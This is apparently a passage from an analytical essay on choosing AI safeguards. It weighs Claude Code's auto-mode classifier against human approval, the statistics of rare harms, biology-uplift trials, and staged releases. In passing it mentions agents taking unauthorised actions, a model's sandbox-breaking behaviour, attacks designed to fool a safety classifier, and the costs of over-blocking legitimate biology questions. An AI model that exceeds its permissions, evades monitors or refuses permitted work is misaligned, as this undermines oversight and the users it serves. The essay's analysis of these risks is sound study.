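| Careful reviewer | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Classifier and careful reviewer | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If a dangerous command does 10 hours of harm, having the average tester approve commands is worse than having no checks, because the prompts take more time than they save. Adding the tester to the classifier is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about 490 hours, because the tester catches only six more dangerous commands in 1,053.

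The same method applies to the classifier's design. In the March tests, the fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Using the values in the table, the second stage is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 22 hours. This threshold is very rough because the difference in misses depends on about five of the 52 actions.

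### If the reviewer is careful

The choice between the classifier and a careful reviewer depends on how bad the harm is. With the same assumptions, the reviewer is better if a dangerous action does more than about 27 hours of damage. This break-even point changes with the other figures:

- If careful review takes 30 seconds per prompt instead of 10, it rises to about 82 hours.
- If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, it rises to about 270 hours.
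- If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions instead of 11%, it falls to about 17 hours.
- If it misses 25%, as in the mixed case above, it falls to about 11 hours.

On the tasks in the stress test, a careful reviewer who still caught 99% of unauthorised actions would be better if such an action did more than about 20 seconds of damage.

No study cited here found reviewers who catch 99% of harmful actions. When a harmful action does 100 hours of damage, a person who takes 10 seconds per prompt needs to catch about 92% of them to do better than the classifier. Few people are likely to keep that up over hundreds of prompts, but someone who reviews only a few important actions might.

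This is a good reason to choose the method of approval based on the action. A developer could leave routine commands to the classifier and personally approve changes to live databases or messages to other people. Some engineers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way, and Claude Code lets users choose which kinds of action require an approval prompt. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

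A developer that doesn't know how careful its users are could apply minimax regret, choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose its users are either all like the average tester or all like the careful reviewer, and the harm is 100 hours. Per 1,000 actions, the largest regret is about 97 hours for no checks, 78 for manual review, 8 for the classifier alone and 2 for requiring approval from both the user and the classifier, so the developer would require both. If the harm is only 10 hours, the classifier alone is best for either kind of user. People might also become less careful if they know a classifier is checking too, which would weaken the case for using both.

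### Choosing a default

Anthropic was choosing a default, so it also matters what people do when they dislike it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks off. For those users, the classifier should be compared with having no checks.

Suppose everyone who kept manual mode was a careful reviewer and the harm is 100 hours. Moving them all to the classifier would lose about 7 hours per 1,000 actions, while moving someone from no checks to the classifier would save about 89. If all sessions contain the same number of actions, the new default is worthwhile as long as about a quarter of the sessions that used to run without checks switch to it. More would need to switch if many of those sessions already run in isolated containers, where an agent can do less damage.

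In March, Anthropic said auto mode was mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August decision extended it to users in general, on the grounds that most of them don't review prompts carefully. The tester study supports that claim, but it doesn't contradict the earlier advice to careful reviewers.

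### Testing one's own product

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work for longer. The company ran the March tests and the usage analysis, hired the vendor for the tester study, commissioned the prompt-injection test and worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on the attacks designed to fool the classifier. It therefore had a say in which dangers to test, what to compare them with and which results to publish.

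Anthropic's reports include unfavourable results, such as the 17% miss rate. Apollo also tested the improved classifier on separate attacks that Anthropic never had access to, so Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. However, Anthropic published no comparison of false blocks, although it concluded in August that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested.

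The main risk is that the trial favoured the classifier. A stricter significance test would not solve this problem, because a result of 800 to 6 would pass any reasonable one. An outside group could check for bias by giving people and the classifier the same set of real actions in which agents went too far, including file edits, along with some safe actions to measure false blocks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison accepts that automatic approval is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

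The classifier has also changed since these tests. A September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists about 30 kinds of action that newer versions block by default, including deleting important resources that the agent didn't create. Some rules have loosened. Newer versions usually let the agent push changes directly to a project's main branch, for example, which earlier ones blocked. Most edits to project files still skip the classifier, so the main gap found in the stress test probably remains.

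Auto mode has since become the default for Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic notes that its August data apply only to Claude Code. Many people who use the other apps are not software developers and will delegate tasks such as email and purchases. Yan's study is closer to that situation, and it found that automatic review stopped no more overreach than people did.

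## What can a trial say about a harm too rare to appear in it?

In Anthropic's test of who should approve commands, the test software inserted a dangerous command into every session. Nobody can stage the worst harms this way. A developer may fear that someone will use its chatbot to help make a biological weapon, but a trial of ordinary size will almost certainly record no such case, whichever safeguard is in place.

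When a harm occurs in neither arm of a trial, the comparison depends on more common outcomes, such as false blocks. A light filter causes fewer of these than a strict one, so it scores better. A company that relied only on such data would drop every safeguard against rare harms, including those that work.

### The rule of three

Suppose a harm occurs with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent conversations. The chance of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

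$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial with 290 users is large enough to choose between two filters on ordinary outcomes. But if none of those users suffers a particular harm, it could still affect up to about 1% of users. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a harm never occurs in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. By the same rule, ruling out a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations takes about three million conversations without a case.

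Even a product that is safe enough will often fail this test. If the true rate is one in two million, half the limit, there is a 78% chance of at least one case in three million conversations. One case raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, so the company would then need 4.7 million conversations in total with no second case. To have a 90% chance of no cases in the first three million, a product needs a true rate below about one in 28 million.

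### Repeating the same tests

The rule of three requires independent trials, so repeating the same scenarios adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests, as with the 720 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Code. Suppose a filter fails half the time on one kind of request in 500 and always stops the rest, for a true failure rate of one in 1,000. If a company picks 300 kinds of request at random and tries each one 1,000 times, it has a 55% chance of picking none that get through, in which case it sees no failures in 300,000 attempts.

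If the company applied the rule of three to the attempts, its upper bound would be one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low. Applying the rule to the 300 kinds of request would give a valid but much less reassuring bound of 1%.

The outcomes of attempts at the same scenario may be only partly correlated. A common correction divides the number of attempts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $m = 1{,}000$ and a correlation of 0.1, the 300,000 attempts give about as much information as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound is roughly one in 1,000.

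A bound for randomly picked requests also doesn't apply to someone trying to misuse the model, because that person will keep using whatever works.

### A tiny probability and a disputed loss

Suppose a filter makes each conversation worth one cent less to users and completely prevents a rare catastrophe. The filter is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe per conversation, multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause, is more than one cent.

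| Assumed loss | Filter is worthwhile if the probability exceeds | Conversations without a catastrophe needed to rule this out |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 300 trillion |

After three million conversations without a catastrophe, the company knows only that the probability of one in any given conversation is between zero and about one in a million. The filter is not worthwhile anywhere in that range if the loss is $1,000, but if the loss is $1 billion, it is worthwhile in almost all of the range, and no feasible test could show that it is not.

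Under minimax regret, the company compares the most it could lose by having the filter (one cent per conversation) with the most it could lose by not having it (a millionth of the assumed loss, minus one cent). It therefore keeps the filter if the assumed loss is above a break-even figure of $20,000. A thousand times as much testing would raise that figure to $20 million, still far below any plausible cost of a pandemic, so the choice depends much more on the assumed loss than on the data. As with the disputed weights for the AI tutors, the break-even figure is probably the most useful thing a developer can publish.

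### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology safeguards are based partly on the belief that AI models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

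The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The table compares the results with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with forecasts by experts and experienced forecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The ratio of the two observed rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing, or cut it by three-quarters. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

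More common outcomes suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

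Models seem to help much more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Most laboratory studies have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two others, with eight and ten participants.

Developers sometimes read too much into such results. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared how much its new model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for making a dangerous virus. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small trial that compares two models with each other is weak evidence for that conclusion.

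The trial by Hong and colleagues is also out of date as a guide to current models, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states, based on the company's own assessments, that Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises a later assessment of chemical and biological risks for relying largely on subjective evidence, and notes that Anthropic had disclosed no independent review of it.

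### What minimax regret implies for a biology safeguard

The trial can still show how the choice of safeguard would depend on the size of the harm. The difference between the two completion rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 by a standard formula. An extra source of advice seems unlikely to make novices much worse, so we can suppose the true effect is between 0 and 7 points.

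The other numbers here are invented. Blocking biology questions deprives legitimate users of $100 million worth of usefulness a year, and the block is completely effective. Each year, ten novices with bad intentions attempt this kind of work. Without the safeguard, AI could add up to 0.7 successes a year (ten times 7%).

| Average harm per success | Largest regret, no safeguard | Largest regret, safeguard | Choice |
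|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | $100 million | No safeguard |
| $200 million | $40 million | $100 million | No safeguard |
| $1 billion | $600 million | $100 million | Safeguard |
| $100 billion | $69.9 billion | $100 million | Safeguard |

The company's choice changes when the average harm per success reaches about $290 million. Most people who completed the tasks would still be far from causing an outbreak, because the trial left out steps such as obtaining materials. If one success in 1,000 led to a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the average harm would be $1 billion. If it were one in 100,000, the average would be $10 million, and the company would make the opposite choice. The trial provides no evidence for choosing between these two rates. The number of people who would try is also a guess, and if it were ten times higher, the choice would change at about $29 million instead.

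The table covers only the effects that remain plausible after the trial. By a rough calculation, the minimax-regret rule fixed before the trial would mean keeping the safeguard after this result only if the average harm exceeded about $2 billion.

The empirical success rule, which follows the trial's estimate, would remove the safeguard in every row because the group with AI did slightly worse. With an average harm of $100 billion, the rule's regret could reach about $6 billion, compared with $100 million for ignoring the trial and keeping the safeguard. The rule works well when either mistake could be equally bad, but here wrongly removing the safeguard could be much worse than wrongly keeping it.

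### False blocks and vetted access

The $100 million represents the harm from false blocks. Developers have the data to measure this harm, but their published figures are hard to use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that safeguards across all topics trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some of those sessions contain requests Anthropic means to block. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, and in August it cut biology blocks by about 85%.

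Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing found about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and 55% fewer blocks overall. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology questions as often as the August version of Fable 5, then Fable 5.2 blocks them about 9% as often as Fable 5 did at launch.

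But these are changes in the total number of blocks, so we can't get the false-block rate from them. A filter could also trigger less often because it misses more harmful requests, although Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Anthropic sends blocked biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5, so a user who is wrongly blocked still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. If this reduced the annual cost in the example from $100 million to $20 million, the safeguard would need to prevent only a fifth as much harm to be worthwhile.

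Professional researchers lose the most, because the August version still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Developers offer some of them a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI selects institutions with service agreements for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, taking into account their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of friction.

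Vetting assigns safeguards by user characteristics that are harder to fake than a writing style. But the people who pass are more skilled than novices, so wrongly approving one could do more harm. Suppose access is worth $10,000 a year to a researcher, and that it would raise a malicious researcher's chance of success by 50 percentage points, with an average harm of $1 billion per success. Access is then worthwhile only if fewer than one vetted researcher in 50,000 is malicious in a given year. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 150,000 researcher-years without an incident.

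### Maximin for catastrophes

Some people would avoid these calculations for catastrophes by applying maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited situations where probabilities are unreliable, people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to outcomes nobody could accept. The first and third conditions describe biological weapons well.

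The second is doubtful, because the gains from AI in biology could include new medicines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce people's welfare. He accepts that it may make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities to terrible outcomes, but sees a problem when preventing those outcomes would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. A new technology may also have some chance of producing a "miracle", the reverse of a worst case.

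Maximin and minimax regret led to similar choices in the biology example because the value of the blocked answers was known. Maximin favors keeping the safeguard if the average harm exceeds about $140 million, roughly half the threshold for minimax regret. Suppose instead that the blocked answers could be worth anything from $100 million to $10 billion a year, and that the average harm is $1 billion per success. Maximin then favors keeping the safeguard, because removing it could leave people $600 million worse off than keeping it. Minimax regret favors removing it, because keeping it could mean giving up $10 billion.

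Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, may also fail to settle the choice, because both options can have equally terrible worst cases. For example, a safeguard that slows vaccine research could make a natural pandemic worse, and someone might consider that as bad as the deliberate attack the safeguard is meant to prevent.

### Failure, spread and severity

Another approach is to estimate the expected loss in parts. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, using this identity:

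$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\; P(H \mid F, A)\; E[S \mid H, F, A].$$

$A$ is the whole system, including its safeguards, and $L_F$ is the loss caused by a particular kind of failure. The three factors are the probability of the failure $F$, the probability that the failure spreads past the other controls and causes harm $H$, and the average severity $S$ of that harm. For a biology filter, tests with dangerous questions provide evidence about the first factor. The laboratory trial provides evidence about part of the second, but severity has to be estimated from other sources.

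Splitting up the problem can make a tiny probability easier to test. Suppose an attacker must get past a filter, a team that reviews suspicious accounts, and a supplier's checks on orders. If 300 independent tests of each find no failures, each failure rate is below about 1%, so the chance of getting past all three is below one in a million. That takes 900 tests instead of three million, although confidence in the combined result may be as low as about 86%.

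The second factor is hard to estimate because it applies only to cases that get past the filter. The company should test its reviewers on such cases, but it has found none and has to invent them. If the attackers who can get past the filter are also better at deceiving reviewers, the true probability could be far higher than one in a million.

Severity raises the same problem. Suppose 90% of people attempting misuse are novices who would do $1 million of harm each, and the filter misses 1% of their requests. The other 10% are experts who would do $1 billion of harm each, and the filter misses half of their requests. Multiplying the overall miss rate (5.9%) by the average severity ($100.9 million) gives an expected loss of about $6 million per attempt. The correct figure is $50 million, because experts make about 85% of the attempts that succeed. Srivastava's identity avoids this error by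 using the average severity of the failures that cause harm.

The identity covers only harm that follows a technical failure. If a model correctly answers an innocent-looking question and the answer later helps an attacker, no technical failure has occurred, and Srivastava treats such misuse separately. The procedure also doesn't let a developer set aside an outright prohibition in exchange for business benefits, and it classifies a system as high-consequence even if safeguards are in place. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions.

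### Releasing to a few people first

A developer can also release a system to a small group and see what happens. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this choice over two periods. In the first, a regulator either allows a full release or requires a beta test on a limited number of users. In the second, it decides from the test results whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

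Let $u$ be the value of the system to each user, $\sigma_i^2$ the harm that users should expect to themselves, and $\sigma_e^2$ the harm that the regulator expects each additional user to cause every person in a population of $N$. The regulator should allow immediate release if

$$u - \sigma_i^2 \ge (N+\chi)\,\sigma_e^2,$$

where $\chi$ is the developer's own exposure to the harm. An unregulated developer considers only $\chi$ and ignores the harm to the other $N$ people, so it releases too readily.

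The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs, taxing harm after it occurs leads to the right decisions. But the developer may be more optimistic. Suppose each additional user gains $50, and the regulator expects that user to cause $80 of harm to others, while the developer expects $20. The developer expects to pay only $20 in tax, so it goes ahead. Limited liability makes this worse, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe.

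The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. This can work for the final release decision, since a high enough tax makes any release unprofitable. But it doesn't reliably produce a beta test of the right size, because an optimistic developer thinks a test is more likely to end in a profitable release and so wants a larger test. The regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it can't observe, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

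A direct limit on the number of testers avoids this problem. The best number is

$$\mu_1 = \kappa \,\min\left\{\left[\alpha \Lambda \frac{N}{\kappa}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\, 1\right\}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of testers that would be certain to produce useful information, $\alpha$ describes how the chance of learning something depends on the number of testers, and $\Lambda$ is the expected future gain per person from that information, divided by the net harm of adding one tester now. If the population is one million, $\kappa$ is 10,000, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\Lambda$ is 0.01, the regulator would allow 2,500 testers, with a 50% chance of learning something useful. A developer that put $\Lambda$ at 0.02 would choose 10,000 testers.

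Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a test. They accept that taxes on actual harm may work better when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risks.

### What a limited release can miss

In this model, a small test is always worthwhile if the regulator doesn't allow immediate release and the system can later be withdrawn, because even a few testers are assumed to have a reasonable chance of producing information. That assumption is plausible for common harms but not for very rare ones. If one user in a million would cause a catastrophe, a test on 10,000 people has a 99% chance of showing nothing. A full release to a million people would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

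A trial may also miss harms because of who the testers are. A company that vets its testers tries to exclude anyone who would misuse the system, so it learns little about such people. Other harms depend on scale and may not appear until millions of people use a system.

Some harms also take time to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues allow short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, but assume that on average it neither overstates nor understates it. Misuse probably violates this assumption, because an attacker needs time to learn what a system can do and more time to act. A first month with little misuse would then make the system look safer than it is.

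A developer learns more from a limited release by looking for early signs of harm than by waiting for the harm itself. If one user in 2,000 asks for dangerous help, a test on 10,000 people should include about five such users, and the developer can check how the safeguard handled their requests. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, where nine people finished, the intermediate steps revealed more about the models than the final outcome did.

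The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. If it can't, the beta test has no value in the model, and the regulator should either allow a release immediately or forbid it. This applies to AI systems whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. The developer could still run a limited test on its own servers before publishing the weights, but users could later remove safeguards that were in place during the test.
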